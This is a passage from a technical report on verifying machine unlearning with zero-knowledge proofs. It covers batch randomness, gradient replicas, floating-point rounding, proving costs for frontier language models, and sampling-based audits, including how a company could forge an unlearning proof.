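In the last row, the VRF hardly helps. Wang and colleagues leave the value of $p$ to future research because it depends on the model, the data and how close a match has to be. Their theorem therefore compares two probabilities without showing that either is small.

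*The Measure of Deception* (2025) works towards such a bound by putting an upper limit on the volume of the set of records that can imitate a given gradient. Turning that volume into a probability requires further assumptions about how the data are distributed. The paper's analysis of batches also assumes a twice-differentiable loss function, which excludes networks with ReLU activations.

The definition of a match is also too broad because it includes any resemblance to any possible batch containing the removed record, even a batch the company never trained on. If a random batch resembles such a batch by chance, no information about the removed record has entered the new model.

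A better argument for random batches does not depend on $p$. If the company could not adapt the batches to the removed record, the new weights depend only on the retained set, the agreed settings and the random numbers. They may still be close to the old weights, but that could also have happened if the record had never existed. This argument works only if the company makes its commitments in the right order.

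### When to commit to the key and the data

The numbers look random to outsiders, but the company can compute all of them as soon as it has its key. Wang and colleagues point out that it can do so at any time before unlearning, which saves time later, but this early access also gives a dishonest company time to prepare.

A company that chooses its key after collecting the data can generate a million keys and register the one whose batches it likes best. Wang and colleagues have the company register its key with a public-key infrastructure but do not say when. Even if it registers the key first, a company that knows which positions will form each batch can arrange its records accordingly or add some of its own. The input string must also be fixed, or the company can try different strings instead of different keys. Wang and colleagues do not specify what the string contains.

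In a safe sequence, the company would register its key, commit to the dataset in a fixed order, and only then receive an unpredictable public value, such as the result of a lottery draw. Each input string would consist of this value and the number of the training step. The company could even hash this string to pick the records instead of using a VRF. ZkAudit already takes the order of the records from a public source of randomness.

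zkUnlearner masks deleted records instead of removing them, so every record keeps its position. Each retraining can therefore reuse the batches from the original training run, with the deleted records contributing nothing. The company would then have no new choice to make when a request arrives. If each retraining used a new public value instead, the company would have to commit to the mask before the value appeared. Otherwise it could try different combinations of pending requests and process the one whose result suited it best.

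The starting weights, the learning rate and the number of epochs must also be fixed in advance. Even with a fixed order, a company that could stop after any of 100 epochs would have 100 models to choose from.

### Records with similar gradients

Random batches don't help if the retained set contains a copy of the removed record, because training on the copy could have produced the same model. Thudi and colleagues compare training to building a Lego castle with blocks borrowed from friends. If two friends lend identical blocks and the one whose block is in the castle asks for it back, the builder can return the other friend's unused block and leave the castle unchanged.

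Wang and colleagues call a record a gradient replica if its gradient is nearly the same as that of the removed record, even if the records themselves look different. They propose that before each update the company prove, for every record $m$ in the batch, whether

$$\lVert \nabla\mathcal{L}(x_m, y_m) - \nabla\mathcal{L}(x_u, y_u) \rVert \le \xi$$

where $u$ is the removed record and $\xi$ an agreed threshold. The proof flags any record that meets this condition. In the example with one weight, the difference between two gradients is the difference between the correct outputs. With $\xi = 2$, a proof for the removal of B would flag E, because their outputs are 10 and 8.

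For a linear regression and a batch of 50, this proof took 0.62 seconds, compared with 0.37 seconds for the training step itself. This is surprising because Wang and colleagues report only hundreds of constraints for the check, far fewer than for training. The work also grows with the number of deletions. If the company has removed 1,000 records and trains in batches of 50, it must compute 1,050 gradients per step instead of 50.

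The threshold $\xi$ is hard to set. As a model fits its training data better, the gradients of most records shrink. Once they are all shorter than $\xi/2$, any two are within $\xi$ of each other, and the proof flags every record as a replica. The check also compares records one at a time, so it misses combinations. For example, the batches {A, E} and {B, C} have the same effect, but with $\xi = 1$ the proof would flag neither A nor E as a replica of B. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that finding such combinations would take a very large search.

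They also leave open what should happen to a flagged record. Removing it could violate the rights of its owner, who has not asked for its deletion. It would also let people sabotage a model by submitting copies of other people's records and then asking for the copies to be deleted. Keeping the record still meets the definition of exact unlearning, since the record belongs to the retained set.

Eisenhofer and colleagues note that the company could also create a replica itself by adding deleted data again under the name of an invented user. A public log of all additions would help detect this, but an honest user may have the same data. Their framework does not cover this problem.

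### Fixed seeds and full-batch training

Eisenhofer and colleagues tested their framework by training on one record at a time. Any random numbers come from the public seed that the parties agree on before the first round. Wang and colleagues are therefore incorrect when they say that the framework works only with full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses the whole dataset.

This already prevents the company from choosing a new order after a deletion request. With exact unlearning, the state contains the remaining records, the company published the hash of that state in an earlier round, and the seed has not changed. If the company retrained in a different order, it would fail the check on the state or on the training function.

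Wang and colleagues are right that the framework has no specific defence against forging when the company first adds records. The company knows the seed by then and decides which records to add in each round and in what order. Eisenhofer and colleagues also let the company run the setup that generates the public parameters. The company could instead commit to its records first and then take the seed from an unpredictable public value. This would close the gap, but the framework would have to allow new seeds in later rounds.

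Deterministic methods, such as amnesiac unlearning and ZK-APEX, avoid the problem because the committed inputs allow only one result. The company has no order to choose, though it can still cheat by committing to false inputs. For simple models with a single best solution, a proof that the gradient is zero has the same advantage, since every training order that reaches the solution produces the same weights.

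Full-batch gradient descent is deterministic once the starting weights and settings are fixed. Each step adds up the gradients of all the records, and in a finite field the sum is the same in any order. But each step takes as much computation as an epoch of small-batch training.

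## How far the proofs are from frontier language models

VeriLoRA has proved training steps on larger models than any other published system, with up to 13 billion weights. Frontier models are larger still, and companies train all their weights on far more text. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is a good comparison because Meta published details of its training. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ arithmetic operations for that training, on 16,384 H100 graphics processors. At the usual six operations per weight per token, that is about 15.6 trillion tokens.

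| | VeriLoRA's largest model | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 13 billion | 405 billion |
| Training steps | Proved one at a time | Around a million |
| Text | One short text per step | 15.6 trillion tokens |
| Share of weights trained | Under 0.1% | All |
| Number format | Fixed point | Floating point |
| Machines | One graphics processor | 16,384 graphics processors |

Llama's training run is still a reasonable yardstick. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discloses that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, or at most 2.6 times as many as Llama. Some took far fewer, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, cited in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The statement covers only most of the models, so the largest may have taken more. The computation needed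 for a proof depends on the amount of arithmetic, not the model's capability, so more efficient training also reduces the computation needed to prove a model of a given ability.

### Weights, texts and machines

The number of weights is one of the smaller gaps. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, measured VeriLoRA again on an A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. The test was not independent, because Wang helped build VeriLoRA. With a 2,048-token text, proving one step took 253 seconds for a model with 7 billion weights and 327 seconds for one with 13 billion. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights from there, proving a step on a model the size of Llama would take about 2.8 hours.

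The gap in the amount of text is much larger. The 2.8 hours cover one text of 2,048 tokens, and Llama's training data would fill 7.6 billion such texts.

Training all the weights means the proof has to cover the gradients and updates that LoRA avoids, which increases the arithmetic by up to half. The company also has to commit to the new weights after every step, which for OPT-13B takes more than twice as long as proving a step on one text. But a step in a frontier run averages over thousands of texts, so proving the computation on those texts would still take most of the time.

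Memory limits what a single machine can prove. The 13-billion-weight step took 56 gigabytes at 2,048 tokens, too much for a 40-gigabyte card. Llama's weights alone take up about 810 gigabytes. VeriLoRA handles large models by processing one layer at a time. However, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that no existing system covers training spread over a cluster, where thousands of processors exchange activations and gradients at every step.

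### Fixed-point stand-ins for floating-point training

Graphics processors usually train language models in BF16, a floating-point format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. The exponent lets BF16 represent both very large and very small numbers, but each number has only eight significant binary digits. From 256 to 512, for example, BF16 contains only even numbers. The sum 256 + 1 falls halfway between two of them and rounds back to 256, so the order of additions matters:

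$$(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, \qquad 256 + (1 + 1) = 258$$

In a finite field, both sums are 258. Processors reduce the problem by adding BF16 products in the more precise FP32 format, but FP32 also rounds after every addition.

Sumcheck tests whether a matrix product satisfies an equation between polynomials. The equation requires exact sums, so a product with thousands of rounded additions doesn't satisfy it. A circuit can instead reproduce the rounding by splitting each number into sign, exponent and fraction. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this takes about 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition. At that rate, multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices would take about 6 trillion constraints, while sumcheck has to process only about 50 million matrix entries.

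Existing systems therefore convert the model to fixed-point numbers and prove the computation on that version. For inference, the difference is usually tolerable because rounding affects only a single pass through the model. A company can also avoid the mismatch by answering queries with the fixed-point model. Xia and colleagues cite evidence that 12-bit integers closely preserve the output of small language models.

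Each training step starts from the weights the previous step rounded, so small differences can grow over a million steps. The fixed-point run may end with quite different weights from the run on the graphics processors, in which case the proof guarantees nothing about the model the company actually uses. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this unacceptable because they want to verify which operations a company's processors performed, for instance to enforce an international agreement.

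Proofs of unlearning have a narrower purpose, because users need to know how the current model was produced, not what the processors did in the past. The company and its users could therefore agree on fixed-point training from the start, and the company could deploy exactly the weights in the proof. Xia and colleagues say it is an open question whether a large model trains well this way. Fixed-point training also wouldn't help with models already trained in BF16. For those, a company could convert the finished weights to fixed point, commit to them and prove only the unlearning steps that follow. It would then have to deploy the converted model, because a proof about a rounded copy doesn't cover the original.

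A proof that follows floating-point rounding poses a different difficulty because the company must be able to repeat its training exactly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that this adds 1.6% to 8.2% to the training time of a 7-billion-weight model on eight H100s. When several processors share a single matrix product, existing settings for adding their results in a fixed order reduce the bandwidth between the processors by 64% to 89%.

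### The cost of proving a LoRA unlearning run

Suppose a company unlearns a few records by fine-tuning a 13-billion-weight model with LoRA for 1,000 steps, one text at a time. At VeriLoRA's reported speed, the proofs would take 2.9 days on one graphics processor, or about $140 if the processor rents for $2 an hour.

The measurements by Xia and colleagues show how much the result depends on the length of the texts:

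| Length of each text | Time to prove 1,000 steps | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 12 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 512 tokens | 26 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 2,048 tokens | 3.8 days | 13 hours |

In the original tests, verification took 3.7 seconds per step for OPT-13B. Xia and colleagues measured 12.8 to 46.9 seconds for a model of the same size. An auditor could manage the longer times, but individual users probably would not.

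Proving time grows with batch size. With 16 texts per step, proving 1,000 steps would take about 46 days on one processor. But once the company has finished fine-tuning, it knows the weights before and after every step and can prove the steps in parallel. A hundred processors could prove the original, smaller-batch run in about 42 minutes. Computation is therefore no longer the main obstacle to proving unlearning by LoRA. The company would still need a version of VeriLoRA that ties each text to a committed dataset and closes the gaps in the printed protocol.

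### The cost of proving a pretraining run

If the record to be removed was in the pretraining data, exact unlearning means repeating the pretraining. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite costs of $60–120 million for a run like Llama's. They also attribute to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) an estimate that proving a training run would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the run itself. At that ratio, proving the retraining would cost $30–60 trillion.

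The table shows how this changes if the overhead falls. The times assume that the company makes the proof on the same 16,384 processors. The training itself would take about 68 days on these processors at 40% of their peak speed.

| Proving overhead | Cost of the proof | Time on the same processors |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | $30–60 trillion | 93,000 years |
| 50,000 (tenfold lower) | $3–6 trillion | 9,300 years |
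| 500 (a thousandfold lower) | $30–60 billion | 93 years |

For comparison, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of the research group Epoch AI. At that rate, $30 trillion would pay for about 750 years of the company's computing. Even after a thousandfold improvement, one proof would cost the same as nine to eighteen months of that computing, and each new round of deletions would require another proof.

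Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote the factor of 500,000 without its assumptions, and measured overheads are much lower. Xia and colleagues report a factor of 5,000 to 11,100 for VeriLoRA on a 7-billion-weight model, depending on the length of the text. Even this seems too high, because the factor at 2,048 tokens implies that an ordinary training step takes 23 milliseconds, while an A100 running at its theoretical peak would need about 180 milliseconds for the arithmetic. The ordinary step in the comparison probably covered only part of the model. Relative to a complete step, the overhead would be a factor of at most about 1,400, in line with the three orders of magnitude that Liao and colleagues stated.

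For zkLLM, a system that proves a language model's forward pass, the error appears to understate the overhead instead. Xia and colleagues report that proving one layer takes 249 to 341 times as long as running it, but the running time this implies matches all 32 layers. Using the running time of one layer would raise the overhead to between 8,000 and 11,000 times.

In the same set of measurements, zkLLM took 47.8 seconds to prove the forward pass through one layer, or about 25 minutes for the whole model. VeriLoRA took only 253 seconds to prove a complete training step, even though that step includes a forward pass. Either VeriLoRA is far more efficient or its proof covers less of the model than its description suggests.

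If proving costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as training, the proof for Llama would cost $60 billion to $1.2 trillion, which is far below $30 trillion. This estimate assumes that the ratio stays the same when a company trains every weight on a large cluster, which nobody has tested.

### Proofs of inference as a leading indicator

Methods for proving inference usually advance before methods for proving training, because proving a training step includes proving a forward pass. Liao and colleagues' VeriLoRA, for example, extends zkLLM's lookup arguments to gradients.

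Early systems handled only small models. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that ZKML, published in 2024, needed about an hour for a version of GPT-2 with 81 million weights. Later that year, zkLLM proved a forward pass on 2,048 tokens for a 13-billion-weight model in under 15 minutes. However, Xia and colleagues found that with zkLLM's refactored public code, a proof still passes after someone changes the weights. Such a proof would be worthless for unlearning, because the company could change the weights back.

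*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reduced the proving time for GPT-2 to less than 25 seconds, 185 times faster than ZKML. The same year, a paper by Xie and colleagues reported 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 with 8 billion weights on a single processor core. At that speed, proving a 1,000-token answer would take more than 41 hours. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the paper doesn't describe the experimental setup.

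Some newer systems prove a whole generated text at once instead of starting again for each token. Other researchers have roughly confirmed the reported speed of one such system, DeepProve, which is rare. Xia and colleagues reached 57 tokens a minute on a model with 270 million weights, compared with the 64 that DeepProve's developers reported. They could not get it to work on a model with 7 billion weights. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) uses recursion to keep proofs the same size for any model.

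The largest jump came in August 2026, when the startup Attestable announced proofs for Gemma 4 31B, a Google language model with 31 billion weights. The company reports 53 tokens per second on a single H100 for a text of 16,000 tokens. The proofs are 4 to 8 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check them in under 0.7 seconds. Matrix products use 8-bit integers, and the other operations use floating point.

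According to noze, as of 12 August Attestable had not named its proof system or published the finite field, a security analysis, the total proving time or the memory required. Outsiders also had no software to repeat the tests. The company states a security level of 100 bits, but outsiders cannot check this.

Dividing the time per token by the number of weights gives a rough comparison of the systems. The times per token for all but Llama-3 come from Xia and colleagues.

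| System | Model | Hardware | Seconds per token | Seconds per token and billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | One A100 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 124 million | Server processor | 0.68 | 5.5 |
| Xie and colleagues | Llama-3, 8 billion | One core | 150 | 19 |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | Server processors | 0.69–0.94 | 2.6–3.5 |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | One H100 | 0.019 | 0.0006 |

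By this measure, Attestable's system is about 50 times as fast as zkLLM, although part of the gain comes from the newer graphics processor. The systems that run on ordinary processors are far slower for their size, so their results are weak evidence of what is possible for large models.

If the 53 tokens per second include making the proof, a text of 16,000 tokens takes about five minutes. An H100 could run the same text through the model without a proof in roughly 2.5 seconds, so proving takes about 120 times as long. At the same overhead for training, a proof of Llama's pretraining would cost $7–15 billion. That is far less than $30 trillion, but the estimate relies on an unpublished proof system. It also assumes that gradients are no harder to prove than forward passes and that a model can be trained with 8-bit matrix products.

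Better hardware could reduce the overhead further, though speeding up one part of a proof often has little effect on the whole. In one system that Xia and colleagues describe, a graphics processor made sumcheck eight times faster but the complete proof only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster. Their four changes to zkLLM's software reduced its proving time from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds. Another system performs finite-field arithmetic on tensor cores, the parts of a graphics processor built for AI, with a reported 36-fold gain over ordinary code on the same kind of chip. Of the 20 hardware designs that Xia and colleagues reviewed, only three had been tested on neural networks, all of them image classifiers.

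Faster proofs of this kind cannot reduce the overhead to a few percent of the training compute, because the prover still has to process every operation in the run. Proposals that aim for a few percent check only a sample of the run.

### Mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning

Many frontier models, unlike Llama 3.1 405B, are mixture-of-experts models. Each of their layers contains many separate sets of weights, called experts, and a small network called a router picks a few of them for every token. Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion weights but uses only about 32 billion for each token.

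Using only a few experts per token reduces the arithmetic to prove, but the commitments still have to cover all the weights. At the speed VeriLoRA achieved for OPT-13B, committing to a trillion weights would take about 12 hours, and full training would require this after every step. The proof also has to show that the router picked the experts with the highest scores, which takes many comparisons. Since a circuit has a fixed size, it needs spare room for every expert that might receive more tokens than usual. Rounding also matters more, because when two experts have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference between fixed-point and floating-point arithmetic can send a token to a different expert and make the two computations diverge abruptly.

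Reinforcement learning is harder to fit into a proof. The model writes answers, a program, another model or a human judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A complete proof would have to cover the writing, the scoring and the update. The company must fix in advance the random numbers used to pick each token, or it could generate many answers and train on those that suit it. The company can commit to a score that comes from running software or from human judges, but proving a software score would mean putting the software into the circuit, and a human judgement cannot be proved.

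Leaving out reinforcement learning would miss much of what makes current models capable. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan uses this gain to illustrate the effect of reinforcement learning. According to a clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic's figure of $10^{26}$ operations includes this later training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning out of their design for now, but expect to add them without starting over.

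## Proving less than the whole training run

Proving every step of a training run like Llama's would cost billions of dollars, even under favourable assumptions. A company could instead prove a property of the finished model, whatever steps led to it, or prove only a random sample of the steps.

### Closeness to the optimum

Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, prove a property of the finished model. One of their reasons is that a full proof of training often lets the company choose the random seed. They trained 1,000 logistic regressions on each of five public datasets, changing only the seed. On a dataset of chess positions, 13.5% of the confident predictions (those with a probability outside 0.45 to 0.55) changed to the opposite class in at least one of the 1,000 models. No single seed changes all of these predictions,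 but a company that cares about one person's result could search for a seed that changes it, then give a valid proof of that training run.

Their own proof involves no seed. The loss of a logistic regression is convex, and with the usual penalty on large weights it has a single lowest point $w^*$. The company proves that its weights $w$ lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of that point, which Tan and colleagues call $\varepsilon$-vicinity. Nobody has to compute $w^*$. If the curvature of the loss is at least $m$ everywhere, then

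$$\lVert w - w^* \rVert \le \frac{\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}(w) \rVert}{m}$$

The exact value of $m$ is usually unknown, but the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$ guarantees that it is at least $\lambda$. The company therefore proves that the length of the gradient divided by $\lambda$ is at most $\varepsilon$. This takes one pass over the dataset, however long the training took.

In the example where the model predicts the same number for everyone, the curvature is 1. On records A, C and D, the old weight of 5.5 has an average error of 1.5, so the optimum is at most 1.5 away. The actual optimum is 4. Allowing a tolerance avoids a problem with the earlier check on this model, which required a gradient of exactly zero even though rounding often makes that impossible.

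Rounding must never make the computed distance smaller than the true distance. The circuit therefore tracks a lower and an upper limit for every value, and replaces the sigmoid with two piecewise-linear functions, one always below it and one above. If the model's weights are within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the optimal weights, its predicted probability for a record with features $x$ differs from the optimal model's by at most $0.25\,\lVert x \rVert\,\varepsilon$. For example, if $\lVert x \rVert$ is 7 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the difference is at most 1.75 percentage points.

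### Cost and kinds of model

Tan and colleagues made these proofs for logistic regressions on computers with 16 cores and 32 GB of memory:

| Dataset | Records | Features | Proved $\varepsilon$ | Time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 30,162 | 44 | 0.0073 | 13 min | 4.3 GB |
| Heart | 246,013 | 121 | 0.0081 | 4.9 h | 106 GB |
| Chess | 1,048,575 | 19 | 0.0080 | 3.4 h | 203 GB |

These datasets are far larger than the few hundred records that Eisenhofer and colleagues handled. But the proofs are interactive, so every verifier has to complete the whole exchange with the company. If a thousand users of the chess model each verified the proof, the traffic would total about 200 terabytes. The company could instead prove the same statement with a SNARK, which would remove the exchange.

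A SNARK would also lose most of the saving. When it works on bits, the new circuit is up to 246 times smaller than one that proves 1,000 epochs of training. But it still needs about a quarter as many multiplications, which matter more for SNARKs, probably because comparing limits takes many multiplications in a finite field. At that ratio, proving the entire training would take less work for any run shorter than roughly 250 epochs.

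The method needs a convex loss. Tan and colleagues tested it on logistic regression and support vector machines, both linear classifiers. They cite research that rewrites the training of certain neural networks, including some transformers, as convex problems, but they tested none of these. They acknowledge that the method does not apply to networks like those Kaizen handles.

### When the optimum barely depends on the record

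For unlearning, the company would prove that its new model lies close to the optimum on the retained set. With four records, this rules out keeping the old weight, because 1.5 is far above any sensible tolerance. With a million records whose outputs lie between 0 and 10, removing one moves the average by at most 0.00001, so at a tolerance of 0.01 the company could keep its old model and still pass.

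The same happens with logistic regression. If the old model is optimal for $n$ records and the company removes record $d$, the check on the remaining records gives approximately

$$\frac{\lVert \nabla \ell_d(w) \rVert}{\lambda n} \le \frac{\lVert x_d \rVert}{\lambda n}$$

where $\ell_d$ is the loss on that record. For a feature vector of length 7 and $\lambda = 0.1$, the right-hand side is 0.07 with 1,000 records, 0.0023 with 30,000 and 0.00007 with a million. Only the first exceeds 0.01.

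This calculation assumes that the loss is an average, because the approximation errors that Tan and colleagues report are far too small for a sum over tens of thousands of records. Their paper does print the loss as a sum, and if that were correct, $n$ would drop out and the old model would usually fail.

A smaller tolerance would make the check more sensitive. In tests on the Adult data, rounding and the straight-line approximation of the sigmoid together added 0.0066 to 0.0082 to the bound, nearly all of the proved $\varepsilon$. Most of this comes from the sigmoid approximation, and Tan and colleagues expect that more line segments would reduce it with little extra computation. Detecting the removal of one record among a million would require a tolerance more than a hundred times smaller. Removing many records at once is easier to detect because their effects can add up.

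A valid proof still limits the effect of the removed record on predictions, even if the company did nothing. For an ordinary record in a large dataset, that may be what its owner cares about most. But the proof does not show that the weights contain no information about the record. With 44 weights stored to 24 binary digits after the point, a company could stay within a tolerance of 0.01 and still hide around 60 bytes in the last digits, enough for a name and an address.

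### Testing a language model at the end

Language models have no such optimum to measure against. Liang and colleagues' method instead proves the model's loss on texts that the auditor picks only after the company commits to its weights. This prevents the company from adapting the model to the test.

A deletion request undermines this protection, because the company learns from it in advance which records an auditor is likely to test. The company could train the model to do badly on those passages and leave related knowledge in place. An auditor would have to also test texts that were not in the request, such as paraphrases. A low loss is also ambiguous, since a model predicts common phrases well without having seen a particular record. The protocol allows comparisons between two committed models, so the auditor could at least check how much the loss on a passage rose after unlearning.

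Liang and colleagues estimate that, for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and a text length of 512 tokens, the proofs take 41 to 59 seconds to make and less than half a second to check. They timed the parts of the computation separately on artificial numbers and added up the times. They do not report a complete proof for a real model.

### Committing to every step and proving a few

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to check the training itself, but only at random points. Their protocol, which they published in June 2026, is designed for pretraining on a large cluster:

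1. Before training, the company publishes a hash that covers its dataset, its initial weights and a private description of the training procedure.
2. During training, the processors hash six sets of intermediate values per layer at every step. These hashes join a chain, so the company cannot change them later.
3. Devices on the network hash the traffic between machines. Otherwise the company could invent consistent hashes for a run that never took place.
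4. Once the chain is fixed, the auditor reveals a random seed, to which it committed before training. The seed determines which steps, layers and individual numbers the company has to prove.
5. The company loads the stored weights, repeats the chosen steps and proves that the chosen numbers are correct and match the published hashes.

The proof comes from a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a system that can prove that any program written for it ran correctly. Here the program only checks the training. The company supplies the intermediate values from its repeated run, and the program compares them with the hashes and recalculates a sample.

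The sample contains 4,605 random entries from each matrix product. The program recalculates them with the same BF16 and FP32 rounding as the processors, so the company need not convert its model to fixed point. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance that the sample misses all of them is $0.99^{4605}$, or about $10^{-20}$. A lookup table is enough for activation functions, because a BF16 number has only 65,536 possible values.

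Sampling entries reduces the number of constraints for a full step of Llama 3.1 405B from $5.5 \times 10^{18}$ to $2.6 \times 10^{13}$. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving the sampled step would take seven hours on 1,024 processors and cost about $14,000.

However, their calculation uses only 2,048 tokens, whereas a real step of that run averages over about 16 million. Every entry of a weight gradient is a sum over all the tokens in the batch, so recalculating the same number of entries for a whole batch would take about 200 times as many constraints, or roughly $3 million per step. The company could reduce this cost by committing to the gradient of each small part of the batch and proving only some of the parts, but that would add another level of sampling that could miss an error.

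### Estimates for a system nobody has built

The estimated burden on training is small:

| Extra work during training | Share of training cost |
|---|---|
| Making the arithmetic exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% |
| Hashing intermediate values | 0.5–1.5% |
| Storing the weights of the last 100 steps (81 terabytes) | Under 0.1% |
| Total | About 2–10% |

The first row assumes that the measurements on a 7-billion-weight model carry over to one the size of Llama. The second assumes better software than exists today, since a test version of the hashing code added 1.6–3.3%. Proofs are an additional cost. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest 10,000 checks of single operations, 600 checks of one or a few layers and ten full steps, for about $326,000 in total. Nobody has tested the whole system at any scale.

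They expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months (mid-2029) and list thirteen open problems. They consider proving backpropagation in native floating-point arithmetic the riskiest, and nobody has done it even for a model with a million weights. If it were impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. They also need a reliable way to match network traffic to the numbers inside the model.

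Storage limits which steps an auditor can choose. Keeping the weights from every step of a million-step run would take about 810,000 terabytes. Either the auditor therefore has to challenge recent steps while training continues, or the company has to be able to recreate older steps exactly from saved checkpoints.

### The odds of catching one bad step

If a fraction $f$ of the steps deviates from the agreed procedure and an auditor checks $k$ random steps, the probability of checking at least one bad step is

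$$1 - (1-f)^k$$

For a run of a million steps, this gives:

| Bad steps | 1,000 checks | 10,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.99% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | Almost 100% |

Sampling works well against a company that cheats throughout the run, for example by training a larger model than it declared. This is the main use Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have in mind, and they acknowledge that sampling would probably miss a single targeted bad step. To catch one with 99% probability, an auditor would have to check 990,000 different steps, which saves almost no work.

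A single false step can be enough to fake unlearning. Suppose only step 400,000 of the original run used record B. The company presents the old run as its retraining and claims that B was missing from that batch. Every other step is correct, because it follows properly from the weights before it. This is the forging problem again, and the forgery would save the company the $60–120 million that retraining costs.

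An auditor who knows the order of the data can work out where B used to be and check that step. But the company can evade this check by computing step 400,000 honestly without B and then returning to the old weights in the next step. There is still only one false step, and the auditor does not know where it is.

Even a failed check may not prove that a company cheated, because hardware sometimes corrupts numbers without warning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 such events in a run of this size. If each affects a different step, 1,000 random checks would have about a 10% to 63% chance of hitting at least one. A company caught with one false step could therefore blame a faulty chip. Distinguishing cheating from hardware errors is another open problem.

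### Excluding the record from the dataset

The company can prove once, from its commitment to the retained set, that B is absent from that set, and it doesn't need sampling to do so. This doesn't prove that the company trained only on the retained set. The company could also prove, using only hashing, that the batch listed for every step comes from the retained set. But it could still list one batch and train on another, and only a check of that step's computation would reveal the substitution.

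Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that if a company trains on $\alpha$ times as much data as it declared, $Q$ random checks of the inputs will catch the uncommitted data with probability $1 - \alpha^{-Q}$. If the company used ten times the declared data, two checks catch the extra data with 99% probability. But if it added one text to the 7.6 billion in a run like Llama's, 1,000 checks have about a one in 7.6 million chance of catching it.

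A record may also need to be used in many steps to have a lasting effect on the model. If a company secretly keeps using a text in 1,000 different steps, 1,000 checks have a 63% chance of detecting it. A text used only once is harder to detect, but it may also have had little effect. This makes sampling more reassuring for ordinary batches. The same reasoning doesn't apply if the company falsifies a step outright, because returning to the old weights just once restores the effect of every earlier use.

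Two precautions make such a return much less attractive. If the auditor requires network observations from the new run, the company cannot present an old log and skip the computation. If a new public random value determines the order of the batches, the old steps no longer match the required batches. The company would then have to carry out almost a million genuine steps to hide one false step, saving no money and gaining only a chance to preserve some of the record's influence. Sampling could deter a company trying to avoid the cost of retraining, but it gives weak protection against one determined to keep a particular record's influence.

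### Penalties and full replay

Low odds of detection can still deter cheating if the penalty is large enough. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to companies that train models for others. The training company pays a deposit and commits to its results. A committee then repeats randomly chosen parts of the run, and the company loses the deposit if any part does not match its committed results.

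Cheating loses money on average if the chance of detection times the deposit exceeds the gain. If that chance is 0.1%, a company that could save $60 million by skipping a retraining would have to deposit more than $60 billion. Su and colleagues also require that detection be more likely than a false alarm. In their tests, honest parts of a run failed the check up to 1.1% of the time, so a 0.1% chance of detection could easily be too low.

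The checks by Su and colleagues cover more steps than a cryptographic proof can. A single check can repeat 2,000 steps, and the whole system adds 14.3% to the training computation. But the system compares only the beginning and end of each part and allows for differences between processors, so the effect of one record might fall within the tolerance. The committee also needs the data, and the system does not protect its privacy in a dispute.

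An auditor who can repeat the entire training run can catch a single false step without relying on luck. In the method of Srivastava and colleagues, the trainer and the auditor each put the hashes of their saved weights in a Merkle tree. If the roots differ, they compare the two halves of the run, then split the first half that differs, and continue until they reach a single step. With weights saved after every step, about 20 comparisons find the first disagreement in a million steps, and a judge has to repeat only that step. However, the method requires a second full training run and gives the auditor the data.

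Proving only a sample of the training steps saves the most on long runs, but a single false step is also hardest to find in those runs. Unlearning by fine-tuning may take only 1,000 steps, and checking 100 of them would have a 10% chance of catching one bad step. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving all 1,000 steps of LoRA fine-tuning would cost about $140 at VeriLoRA's speed, so there is little reason to sample.

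## From a valid proof to the claim that a record is gone

Suppose a writer asks a company to delete a short story from a language model, and the company replies with a valid proof of unlearning. The proof establishes how certain published hashes relate to one another. To conclude that the story is gone, the writer also needs five premises:

1. The committed dataset is the one the company really used.
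2. The identifier in the request covers every copy of the story.
3. The agreed procedure removes the story's influence.
4. The model that answers users is the committed one.
5. The old weights, their backups and any models derived from them are gone, or nobody uses them.

If any one of them is false, the story can survive despite the proof.

### Premise 1: the committed dataset is the one the company used

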